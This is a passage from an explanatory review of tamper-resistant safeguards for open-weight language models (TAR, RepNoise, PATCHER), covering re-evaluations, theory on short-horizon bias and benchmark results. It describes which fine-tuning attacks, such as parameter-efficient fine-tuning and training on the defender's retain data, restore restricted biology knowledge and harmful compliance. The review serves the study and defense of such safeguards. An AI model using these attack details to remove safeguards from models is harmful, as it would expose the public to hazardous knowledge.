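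Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also broke the safeguard, as Tamirisa and colleagues had already found. Qi and colleagues object mainly to how the summary averaged this result with the others. In the version they examined, only 2 of the 28 attacks used this method and 20 were variations on ordinary fine-tuning with a single dataset, so the method's success barely changed the average. The average depends on how many variants of each attack the evaluators happened to include, but an attacker who knows the results will use the method that works.

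The last attack in the table trained the model on the defender's retain set, the texts meant to preserve its general abilities. These texts should not have taught it restricted biology, yet its accuracy on the restricted questions largely returned. Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR had made the knowledge hard to reach without removing it, and that ordinary training made it accessible again. The retain texts might contain some useful background, but 1,000 steps on them could hardly have rebuilt so much specialist knowledge from nothing.

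A safeguard that fails under training on harmless data could also fail by accident, when an honest user adapts the model for other work. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning on economics texts, forget accuracy barely rose, but they used a much lower learning rate and a more distant subject than that attack did. The two results don't contradict each other, and the conditions between them are untested.

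### What the standard scores missed

Before running any attack on TAR-Bio-v1, Qi and colleagues tested the model with its weights unchanged. It scored close to chance on the plain multiple-choice questions of the standard test. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had either human readers or another language model extract the answers from its free text, it scored above 45%. Part of the apparent safeguard therefore came from the format of the test.

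Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to a significant amount of restricted material in the instruction data they had used to preserve general abilities. They cleaned the data and trained the model again. The new version, TAR-Bio-v2, stayed close to chance in both formats.

The second version still had drawbacks that the original evaluation had largely missed. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results before any attack. For each test of ability, they tried two prompt formats and reported the better score, so an unfavourable format does not explain the lower scores.

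| Measure | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The mathematics and programming results suggest that TAR damages a model much more than its MMLU score had indicated. The loss of about ten points on MMLU had looked substantial but tolerable, but that test only requires the model to rank four letters. The other two require it to write out a solution, and Qi and colleagues found that the TAR models often wrote nonsense instead.

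TAR-Bio-v2 also gave garbled answers to elementary biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions of this kind and measured the fluency of the answers by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the unprotected model, 5.0 for TAR-Bio-v1 and 16.4 for TAR-Bio-v2. The retraining that closed the gap in the first version's safeguard therefore seems to have made the model worse at answering ordinary biology questions.

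A safeguard that holds for 500 steps would be a greater achievement on a model that still writes and calculates well than on one that often produces nonsense. The released TAR models are closer to the second case than their MMLU scores suggest. Qi and colleagues did not train new models with a lower weight on the tamper-resistance loss, so we can't tell from the results whether the damage to the models' abilities is necessary for the resistance.

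### Defenses of other kinds

Qi and colleagues also found fragile results for Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defense that uses no simulated attacks. It trains a model's internal activations on harmful requests to resemble random noise. Its developers had reported that a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At the batch size used, that is about 2,500 steps, far more than TAR's 500.

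When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three learning rates made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. With the standard trainer, the attacks succeeded consistently. The original resistance came partly from a weak attack, whose code calculated the loss on both the text and the filler that pads short texts to equal length. Qi and colleagues corrected this in their version. Even fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

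RepNoise's apparent resistance to 2,500 steps is therefore not evidence that a defense without simulated attacks extrapolates further than TAR. It suggests that a large step count means little until someone has run the same attack on the unprotected model, with sound code, and confirmed that the attack is strong.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) later ran a re-test that went beyond the kind of attack that these defenses simulate. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, they trained their own refusal models with TAR and with SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general abilities. They raised attack success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

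### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim as the evidence changed. In an early version of their abstract, they claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the final version, they claim hundreds of steps. They also changed the evaluation and the assumed attacker.

| | Early version | Final version |
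|---|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of test attacks | up to 28 | 26 in biosecurity, 24 in each other subject |
| Length of test attacks | up to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |

The reduction matters because the threat model determines what counts as success. A safeguard that breaks at 1,000 steps fails under the early version's threat model but may pass under the final version's. Real attackers had not changed in the meantime in a way that made 500 steps a more natural limit. The revised threat model describes the range in which the safeguard had held in testing, and anyone deciding whether to release a model would need a separate argument that attackers will stop by 500 steps.

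The final evaluation had a shorter limit, but its attacks were apparently harder on two of the comparison defenses. One, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over restricted text, had an average forget accuracy after attack of 60.1% in the early version and 65.8% in the final one. The other rose from 57.2% to 66.0%. Both defenses had the same scores before attack in the two versions. TAR's result at 500 steps is therefore a real advantage over them.

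Tamirisa and colleagues rely mainly on this comparison in their reply. They accept that robustness at 1,000 steps varies with the data order, but argue that resisting attacks for 500 steps is still a large improvement over earlier methods, particularly since the simulated attacks last only 64 steps. Qi and colleagues agree that such defenses may force attackers to spend more effort in some cases, but say their point is more that these defenses are hard to evaluate than that these two failed.

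The developers also expect that they can repair specific weaknesses by simulating them. They had already done this for one attack, which combined restricted texts with ordinary ones. When training included no such attack, forget accuracy averaged 58.7% after 500 steps of it. Adding a 64-step version to the simulated attacks lowered that average to 29.7%, and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. The improvement carried over from 64 steps to 500, which is good evidence that short simulations can protect against longer attacks of a known kind. However, someone had to find the successful attack first, and even the final version did not simulate parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

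Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defense withstands, and compare this to how safes are rated. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for TAR might cover about 500 steps of full-weight fine-tuning on restricted biology text, with settings close to those simulated during training. It would have to exclude parameter-efficient fine-tuning, one of the most common ways to adapt an open-weight model.

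## Why does learned resistance give out on longer attacks?

TAR's biosecurity safeguard held for about 500 steps in each data order that Tamirisa and colleagues tried, after which it held up much better in some runs than in others. Several reasons are possible, and they can all be true at once. One follows directly from what the defender minimizes, and another rests on a proved inequality. But the proofs concern simplified attacks, and how much each reason matters in a real language model is still mostly conjecture.

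### The score stops at the last simulated step

TAR's outer loop scores the safeguard at points along a 64-step simulated attack. Two models that behave identically during those 64 steps get the same tamper-resistance loss, even if one would fail at step 65 and the other would last for another 10,000 steps.

A model with a single weight shows how little resistance this demands. Suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and the attacker's loss falls gently, with slope $s$, over a distance $w$ before it drops off a cliff. Each step on the gentle stretch moves the weight by $\eta s$, so the attack reaches the cliff after $w/(\eta s)$ steps. To outlast a simulation of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, the plateau needs a width of

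$$w \geq T_{\text{train}} \cdot \eta \cdot s$$

With 64 steps, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a slope of 1, the width comes to 0.00128. A defender who achieves exactly this width gets a perfect score, but the resistance collapses as soon as a real attacker with the same learning rate goes past the simulated steps. If the attacker doubles the learning rate, it collapses after 32 steps, within the training horizon.

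Training may even favor a narrow plateau. The retain loss penalizes changes in the model's activations on harmless text. If a wider plateau requires larger changes to the model, it raises the retain loss without improving the tamper-resistance score. This is a guess about TAR's training, but it would explain why the resistance has a limit that grows with the training horizon.

TAR's results fit this explanation only roughly. Its simulated attacks also use a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, which requires a plateau twice as wide, so an attack at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ should take 128 steps to cross the narrowest sufficient plateau. In the published run at that rate, the model's predictions stayed close to uniform for about 200 steps, which is not far from 128, but the attacker's loss stayed high for much longer.

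The difference may arise because real attacks don't move the weights in a straight line. If each batch pushed the weights in a random direction, the distance covered would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so going from 64 steps to 500 would take the attack only 2.8 times as far. A plateau with a modest safety margin could then last for many more steps than the simulation, and the step count would overstate how far the defense had extrapolated.

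How a defender can delay the attack also depends on the attacker's optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the defender can make the plateau wider or flatter, because a smaller slope means smaller steps. Adam largely cancels the gradient's scale, so the slope drops out of the formula and the required width becomes roughly $T_{\text{train}} \cdot \eta$. Flattening the loss then no longer slows the attacker. The defender has to widen the plateau or make successive gradients point in conflicting directions, so that the steps cancel.

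The width of the plateau alone does not easily explain one of TAR's weak points. Tamirisa and colleagues report uneven robustness to some learning rates outside the simulated range. They probably mean $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the only peak learning rate among their test attacks that they had not simulated. At that rate, even 500 steps cannot move a weight as far as a simulated attack can, so if only width mattered, these attacks should have been among the easiest to resist. Small steps may be able to follow a narrow path to lower loss that larger steps jump across, which would also fit Qi and colleagues' success with a longer warm-up. One could test this by attacking the same model at several learning rates and recording both the number of steps and the distance at which the loss drops.

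### Raising the attacker's loss or flattening it

Whether resistance lasts even through the simulated steps depends on the defender's choice of loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to raise the attacker's own loss (the cross-entropy), as Henderson and colleagues' method does, that loss spiked only early in the simulated attack. Maximizing entropy instead kept it high throughout. They describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value rather than just making it start higher.

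Learned resistance gives out on longer attacks partly because the defender maximizes the average cross-entropy over the scored points. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a very high loss at one point can make up for low losses at the others. Suppose the loss is 160 at the first of 16 scored points and 2 at each of the other 15. The average is about 11.9, which is higher than the 11.76 for a model that guesses uniformly at every point, even though the attacker has almost fully recovered by the second point. If the defender maximized entropy instead, no point could exceed 11.76, and the average would reach that maximum only if the predictions were uniform at every scored point.

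This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker still recovered quickly even though Tamirisa and colleagues clamped the cross-entropy in their comparison. The clamp removed the incentive for enormous spikes, since the defender gained nothing from pushing the cross-entropy above a ceiling. They set that ceiling at 11.76 in their adaptation of Henderson and colleagues' method.

A further difference is that a model can have a very high cross-entropy while almost all of its knowledge is intact. Imagine a model that would normally give the correct token a probability of 20%. The defender changes it so that it gives 99.999% to one meaningless token and divides the remaining 0.001% among all the others in their old proportions. The correct token now has a probability of two in a million, and the loss is

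$$-\ln(2 \times 10^{-6}) \approx 13.1$$

which is above the ceiling. But the attacker only needs to lower the score of a single token, and the loss returns to its original value of about 1.6. A few steps might be enough, because every example in every batch pushes against the same fault.

The same trick would fail if the defender maximized entropy, because a model that is almost certain of one token has an entropy close to zero. To reach the maximum, the model has to stop preferring any token to any other, so its output no longer shows which continuation it would have ranked first. An attacker then has to rebuild the whole ranking for each context. This makes it plausible that maximizing entropy produces a longer plateau, but the published curves show only how the losses behaved, not whether the cross-entropy models had such a superficial fault.

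Results from the adapted version of Henderson and colleagues' method suggest that raising cross-entropy is less effective than TAR's approach but still helps. Test attacks recovered about 49% of the accuracy the method had removed in biosecurity, 43% in cybersecurity and 21% in chemical security, compared with 17%, 22% and zero for TAR. The two methods may differ in more than the loss, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

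For refusal, TAR uses a preference loss instead, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that this does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. By the end of training, the attacked model almost always preferred the refusal at every point in the simulated attacks. Yet after the test attacks, it fulfilled most harmful requests. The defender had almost fully achieved the training objective, so the defense failed because the objective was too narrow. It covered only 64 steps and one source of harmful data, and it compared two given answers instead of testing what the model would write by itself.

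### Short-horizon bias

Researchers had already run into a similar problem when using meta-learning to tune an optimizer's settings. The usual approach is to simulate short training runs, compare the final losses, and adjust the settings accordingly. Wu, Ren and colleagues showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that settings chosen this way can be very poor for long runs.

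Their main model is a bowl-shaped loss whose directions are independent of each other. Direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$, so the bowl is steep where $h_i$ is large and shallow where it is small. At each step, the optimizer sees the bowl with its lowest point shifted at random, which imitates the noise that comes from training on small batches:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i (\theta_i - c_i)^2, \qquad c_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

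Under plain gradient descent, one step changes the average position and the variance in each direction as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'] = (1 - \eta h)\,\mathbb{E}[\theta], \qquad \mathbb{V}[\theta'] = (1 - \eta h)^2\, \mathbb{V}[\theta] + (\eta h \sigma)^2$$

A high learning rate brings the average position closer to the minimum but also adds more noise. At a learning rate of 0.5, the variance in a steep direction with $h = 1$ settles at a third of $\sigma^2$, and less than 1% of the original distance remains in a shallow direction with $h = 0.01$ after 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, the variance in the steep direction settles at under 3% of $\sigma^2$, but 61% of the distance in the shallow direction remains after 1,000 steps. The lower rate looks better in a short simulation because the lower noise shows up almost at once, while the lack of progress in the shallow direction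 takes much longer to matter.

The bias in this model requires both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, choosing the best learning rate one step at a time is also best for a long run. In a noisy problem with 1,000 directions of unequal curvature, the step-by-step choice left an expected loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimized over all 250.

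Wu and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They chose learning-rate schedules using runs of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the schedule chosen on 100-step runs was more than a thousand times as high as with the schedule chosen on 20,000-step runs.

We can't simply apply this result to TAR. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum, while TAR's defender adjusts the weights the attack starts from and leaves the learning rate to the attacker. A low learning rate is attractive in the short term because it reduces noise, but TAR's defender can't reduce noise.

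A related bias does appear if we give the defender's problem to the same bowl. Suppose the defender can place the starting weights a fixed distance $d$ from the attacker's minimum, in any direction, and wants the attacker's loss to be as high as possible after $T$ steps. Noise adds the same amount wherever the attack starts, so it doesn't affect the choice. In a direction with curvature $h$, the loss that remains because of the starting position is

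$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, (1 - \eta h)^{2T} d^2$$

A steep direction gives the attacker a high loss at first, but gradient descent removes it quickly. In a shallow direction the loss starts lower and lasts longer. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives the best compromise:

$$h = \frac{1}{\eta\,(2T + 1)}$$

A defender who plans for 64 steps therefore chooses a direction almost eight times as steep as a defender who plans for 500 would. This looks right at step 64, when the attacker's loss is 3.3 times what it would be under the longer plan, but at step 500 the loss is less than a hundredth of what it would be under that plan. Averaging the score over earlier points as well, as TAR does, would favour even steeper directions.

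So a short simulation can favour obstacles that the attacker overcomes soon afterwards, even without noise. The early spike in the attacker's loss that Qi and colleagues saw on the TAR models looks like an obstacle of this kind. But the bowl doesn't describe the later part of the attack well, because loss in a bowl falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly, while on TAR it stays on a plateau and then drops. TAR also maximizes entropy instead of the attacker's loss, and Adam's separate step size for each weight can reduce the differences between steep and shallow directions. The calculation supports the idea of short-horizon bias in tamper resistance, but it can't be used to predict how many steps a particular safeguard will last.

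Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that making the simulation less varied does not solve the problem. They simulated each short run on a single repeated batch, which removed the noise, but the method then set learning rates so high that real training became unstable. Something similar could have affected the first TAR models, because a software bug had limited the data orders used to train them.

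### A gradient for a shorter attack

A defender can't easily compute which changes to the weights would help a model resist a 2,000-step attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* proves an upper limit on the error from using a shorter attack and a first-order meta-gradient instead.

The attacker starts from the released weights, $z_0(\theta) = \theta$, and lowers the loss $L_-$ by plain gradient descent:

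$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla L_-(z_t)$$

The defender wants a different loss, $L_+$, to be low after $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. In PATCHER this is the error on safe responses. The ideal update would follow the gradient of $L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))$ with respect to the original weights. By the chain rule, this is

$$g = \left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_{\text{test}}-1} \big(I - \eta \nabla^2 L_-(z_t)\big)\right] \nabla L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}})$$

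where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L_-$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Each factor in the product describes how one step of the attack stretches or shrinks a small change made at the start. The defender actually uses the much simpler

$$\hat{g} = \nabla L_+(z_{T_{\text{train}}})$$

This departs from the ideal by leaving out the whole product and by taking the gradient at the end of the simulated attack instead of at the end of the real one. The relative error is $\sigma = \|\hat{g} - g\| / \|g\|$. If $\sigma$ is zero, the update is exact. If it is below 1, a sufficiently small update is guaranteed to reduce the defender's loss after the long attack, but there is no such guarantee at 1 or above.

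The proof bounds each source of error separately. Let $M_-$ be a limit on how much the attacker's gradient can change per unit of distance, and $M_+$ the same limit for the defender's gradient. Each factor in the product differs from the identity by at most $\eta M_-$, so when the learning rate is small, leaving out $T_{\text{test}}$ factors adds an error of about $\eta M_- T_{\text{test}}$.

The second error builds up over the steps that the defender didn't simulate. One step of the attack moves the weights by $\eta \|\nabla L_-\|$. The proposition assumes that the attacker's gradient is never more than $G$ times as large as the defender's on this part of the path. Each step therefore changes the defender's gradient by at most a fraction $\eta M_+ G$ of its size, and there are $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ such steps. Adding the two errors gives

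$$\sigma \leq \eta \big( M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) \big) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible when the learning rate is small enough. The exact bound, which allows the errors to compound, is

$$\sigma \leq (1 - \eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}}\,(1 - \eta M_+ G)^{-(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})} - 1$$

The table gives the approximate and exact bounds for a 2,000-step attack at two values of $\eta M$, with $M_- = M_+ = M$ and $G = 1$.

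| Simulated steps | Approximate bound | Exact bound, $\eta M = 0.0001$ | Exact bound, $\eta M = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $3{,}950\,\eta M$ | 0.48 | 51 |
| 300 | $3{,}700\,\eta M$ | 0.45 | 40 |
| 2,000 | $2{,}000\,\eta M$ | 0.22 | 6.4 |

Raising the training horizon from 50 steps to 300 lowers the approximate bound by only about 6%. Even simulating all 2,000 steps only halves it, because the defender still leaves out the product. The exact bound (last column) falls faster but stays far above 1, so it guarantees nothing at any of the three horizons.

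PATCHER's robustness improved quickly when its developers increased the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300. They say this closely matches the intuition behind the proposition, and the direction does match. But a 6% fall in an upper bound on the error can't explain a large improvement. The actual error may have fallen much more than the bound, or the longer simulation may have helped another way, such as by exposing the defender to stronger attacks.

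The proposition also applies only to plain gradient descent, with the same data and learning rate in the simulated and real attacks. But PATCHER's own simulated attacks use AdamW on random batches, and many evaluation attacks use different data.

Two of the assumptions become harder to satisfy when a defense succeeds. A successful defense brings the defender's loss close to its minimum along the attacked path, where its gradient is small. The attacker's gradient may still be large there, so $G$ has to be large and the bound becomes weak. The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ must also hold everywhere on the path. If the attacker's loss has a plateau with a sharp edge, its gradient changes quickly at the edge, and the bound has to allow for that rate of change at every step.

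The first term also matters for defenders who simulate longer attacks. When the horizons match, the bound reduces to about $\eta M_- T$, which is 31 times as large for 2,000 steps as for 64. A longer simulation makes the gradient more relevant to a long attack, but the shortcut of ignoring the path may become less accurate. Using the exact gradient would avoid this error but take much more computation.

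### Suppressed or removed knowledge

The remaining explanation is that the safeguard may leave the knowledge in the weights but stop the model from using it. Attackers then only have to restore access, and a longer attack gives them more opportunity to do so. If training has removed the knowledge instead, they have to teach it to the model again.

For refusal, there is direct evidence that the knowledge remains. Kuo and colleagues used attacks without fine-tuning to get harmful answers from models protected with TAR and SEAM, so the models must already have had the knowledge. The researchers trained their TAR models with only 4 to 16 simulated steps, compared with the original 64. The result is less surprising for refusal than it would be for hazardous knowledge, because refusal training teaches a model to withhold answers and was never meant to erase what it knows.

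The evidence on hazardous knowledge is less direct but supports the same conclusion. The model that Tamirisa and colleagues trained without an initial safeguard scored 47.3% on biosecurity questions before any attack, so it still had much of the knowledge when the attack began. They had trained it so that the attack itself would make that knowledge inaccessible.

The full method adds an initial safeguard, which also seems to scramble knowledge more than erase it. The safeguard assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model's activations on restricted text to line up with those vectors at every layer. Test attacks undid most of its effect when it was used alone, but most of those attacks used restricted text, so some of the recovered accuracy could have come from relearning the subject.

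Qi and colleagues' attack comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it used supposedly harmless texts and still restored most of the complete TAR model's accuracy on the restricted subject. A cleaner test would use texts confirmed to contain no relevant biology and give the same training to a model that had never learned the subject. If only the protected model improved, relearning could not be the explanation.

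Not every kind of training seems to bring the knowledge back. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their chemical-security model on economics texts, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 58.6% to 62.8%. Its accuracy on restricted chemistry questions fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.5%, though this was the same mild test used on the biosecurity model.

Suppression would also help explain why, in long attacks on TAR, the loss stays high for hundreds of steps and then drops. Learning a new subject usually lowers the loss gradually, while a sudden drop looks more like the recovery of an ability the model already had. But that ability may not be knowledge of biology. After attacks that TAR resisted, the models had also lost much of their general accuracy, and a model that regains its command of ordinary English will predict any English text much better. Measuring general and restricted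 accuracy throughout a long attack would show whether they return together.

If the knowledge is only suppressed, how long the resistance lasts depends on how well the defender has blocked the ways to recover it, and a short simulation explores few of them. If the knowledge were removed, an attacker with suitable texts could still teach it to the model, but this would take roughly as much data and compute as teaching a model that never had it, even if the defender had simulated only a few steps.

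## Does simulating longer attacks in training extend the resistance?

TAR's biosecurity safeguard lasted longer as Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks in training from 8 steps to 64. TAR runs a new attack for every outer-loop update, so making the attacks ten times as long takes about ten times as much computation. PATCHER avoids most of this computation by reusing each simulated attack for many updates. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* contains the most direct evidence on longer simulations, but it covers only refusal, and PATCHER's own developers produced all of that evidence.

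### One attack for a thousand updates

PATCHER starts from a model that follows instructions but has no safety training. In the attack stage, the defender copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy for 300 steps on harmful requests with compliant answers. Subtracting $\theta$ from the attacked weights gives the attack vector $\delta$, which is the change in each weight.

In the defense stage, the defender returns to the unattacked weights and updates them 1,000 times to minimize

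$$\alpha \cdot L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the model's error on safe responses to harmful requests. The part with $\delta$ is low if the model still refuses after the attack, and the other part is low if it refuses when nobody has tampered with it. The developers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The attack vector stays fixed for all 1,000 updates while $\theta$ changes. The defender then simulates a new attack from the updated weights, and goes through both stages 15 times.

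Simulating 15 attacks of 300 steps each takes 4,500 attack steps, while simulating a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense updates would take 4.5 million. Ordinary safety training in the same study ran 15,000 steps in an hour. At that speed, 4,500 steps would take 18 minutes and 4.5 million would take 300 hours.

| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 |
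| TAR, retrained for comparison | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 |
| PATCHER, both stages in parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 |

Most of PATCHER's extra time probably goes to the defense updates, which calculate the loss at two sets of weights instead of one. The parallel version simulates attacks and updates the defense at the same time on separate processors, so the defender uses an attack vector from slightly older weights. With 500 simulated steps per attack, it resists about as well on one set of test requests (a 19.0% attack success rate instead of 18.2%) but less well on another (26.1% instead of 18.1%).

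Reuse has a cost in accuracy, because the attack vector goes out of date as the defender's weights change. The developers bound the resulting error in the defender's gradient after $k$ updates with the same vector. For simulated and real attacks of equal length $T$, it is

$$\sigma \leq B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3)$$

$B_\eta$ is the error from ignoring the attack path, and it is present even without reuse. Reuse adds a term that contains the square of the learning rate, so the term is negligible if the learning rate is small enough. Whether it is small enough here depends on the unknown constants $M_-$ and $M_+$. Suppose both equal $M$, with $T = 300$ and $k = 1{,}000$. Reuse then raises the exact bound only from 0.030 to 0.034 if $\eta M$ is 0.0001, but from 0.35 to 2.4 if $\eta M$ is 0.001, well past 1, where the guarantee disappears.

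With 200 updates per attack vector, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% after the test attack. It was 11.0% with 500 updates and 18.2% with 1,000. The developers used 1,000 for their main results, so a defender with more compute could do considerably better. If the total number of defense updates stays at 15,000, using each vector 200 times requires 75 simulated attacks, or about an hour and a half of attack steps. That is five times as many different attacks as with 1,000 updates per vector, so fresher vectors may not be the only reason for the improvement.

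Although the defender reuses the same vector so often, the training curves suggest that the model learns more than how to cancel that vector. The simulated attacks became less effective at raising the loss on safe responses as training went on, even though each one used newly sampled data. By the end, they raised it more slowly than the same attack did on a model with ordinary safety training.

### Results after 2,000 steps

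The main test uses the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack runs for 2,000 steps, nearly seven times the training horizon, on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The developers repeated it with five random seeds and measured ASR on three sets of harmful requests. The harmful examples normally come from BeaverTails, the same collection used in the simulated attacks, but the developers also ran the attack with examples from two other collections.

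| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| BeaverTails | PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ordinary safety training | 70.4% | 29.8% | 66.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PATCHER | 37.1% | 18.8% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | Ordinary safety training | 76.1% | 25.2% | 71.1% |
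| Toxic-DPO | PATCHER | 71.4% | 15.7% | 57.3% |

PATCHER cut the attack success rate by more than half when the attacker's data came from the same source as the data in the simulated attacks. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, PATCHER made little difference on AdvBench but still helped on the BeaverTails requests, perhaps because these resemble the requests the defender trained the model to refuse.

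After the standard attack, the retrained TAR model had an attack success rate of 91.2% on AdvBench, much higher than the model with ordinary safety training. TAR's short training horizon can't explain this, since ordinary safety training simulates no attack. The retrained model seems to have been bad at refusing even before the attack. A prompt-only jailbreak succeeded on 40.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% for the model with ordinary safety training.

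PATCHER's developers also changed the original method when retraining the model. Besides cutting the batch size, they weighted tamper resistance against retention 4 to 1, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had used 0.1 to 1 for refusal. They ran more outer-loop updates than the original, 250 rather than 100, but the comparison with this model is still not good evidence that 300 simulated steps work better than 64. Ordinary safety training is the more useful baseline.

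PATCHER's advantage was smaller on the two larger models. It lowered ASR on AdvBench from 56.2% to 33.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% on Llama3-8B, a relative reduction of about 40% each, compared with 67.5% on the smallest model. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory retraining TAR on Llama3-8B, so they used a checkpoint that TAR's developers had released. That checkpoint's ASR was 80.8%, better than ordinary safety training but worse than PATCHER.

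The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three sets of requests, PATCHER lowered ASR by 59% according to the main judge, but only by 22% to 27% according to four other language models. The developers asked a student to label 650 responses. The student marked 137 as harmful and the main judge marked 139, but only 108 responses were marked as harmful by both. The similar totals support the main judge's overall rates, but the developers did not compare the other judges with the student's labels.

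PATCHER seems to reduce general ability less than TAR did. After an attack that used general instructions instead of mathematics as its harmless data, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for ordinary safety training. The weight $\alpha$ still has to stay moderate, because raising it to 1 lowered ASR further but sometimes made the model incoherent.

### Diminishing returns beyond 300 steps

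The developers also trained PATCHER with simulated attacks of different lengths. Training with 50-step attacks gave little protection against the test attack. ASR fell quickly as they increased the length to 300 steps, but further increases lowered it by less.

Lengthening TAR's simulated attacks from 64 steps to 300 might not help as much as lengthening PATCHER's from 50 to 300 did. TAR's learning rates are up to four times as high, so 64 of its steps can already move a weight almost as far as 300 of PATCHER's. Much of PATCHER's improvement may come from simulating attacks that move the weights as far as TAR's already do.

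The developers suggest that returns diminish because the simulated and real attacks use different data. As both attacks get longer, their paths diverge, so simulating more of one gives less information about the other. The first-order meta-gradient could also contribute, since its error can grow with the length of the attack. Or the model may learn what it can from the simulated attack's harmful data within a few hundred steps, after which the attack vector changes little. Attacking the models with the defender's own data would help separate these explanations, because if returns still diminished, the difference in data could not be the main cause.

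*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a similar limit for a different safeguard, which trains a model out of deceptive behaviour. With simulated attacks in training, the safeguard held when the attacker fine-tuned on ten pairs of examples but collapsed at twenty-five. Doubling the simulated attack to 32 steps changed neither result. Varying the simulated learning rate helped more, roughly halving the success of one attack, to 37.7% and 32.0% on the two models tested, while the safeguard still held at the original learning rate.

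None of these experiments establishes how resistance grows with the training horizon. PATCHER's ablation shows how well models with different training horizons withstand one kind of test attack, but not how many attack steps each model can withstand. Measuring this would require a full curve of ASR against attack steps for every training horizon.

### More steps on the same examples

For the standard version of PATCHER, the developers varied the number of steps in the test attack. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 51.4% lower than with ordinary safety training, averaged over the lengths they tried, and the gap stayed about the same as the attacks grew longer. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that resistance lasts well beyond the 300 steps simulated in training.

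But the additional steps reused the same 200 harmful examples. Later passes mostly trained the model to match the answers in those examples more closely, which doesn't necessarily make it more willing to fulfil other requests. The early test by Henderson and colleagues had the same limitation.

When PATCHER's developers gave the attacker more examples, the defense gradually weakened. They think that attacks on small datasets follow similar paths, which the simulated attacks can cover, while larger datasets make the paths noisier and more likely to reach a weakness. Whether or not this explanation is right, varying only the number of steps is a narrow test of resistance to long attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on keeping hazardous material out of pre-training data, compares earlier attacks by their number of unique examples as well as by steps and batch size.

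The harmless part of the attacker's data also affects resistance. When the developers replaced the mathematics problems with general instructions and kept the share of harmful examples the same, PATCHER's average ASR rose from 20.9% to 42.8%. The ASR for ordinary safety training hardly changed, so PATCHER lost almost all of its advantage. The developers suggest that general instructions interfere more with the learned refusals because they resemble harmful requests more than mathematics problems do.

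### Other learning rates, optimizers and losses

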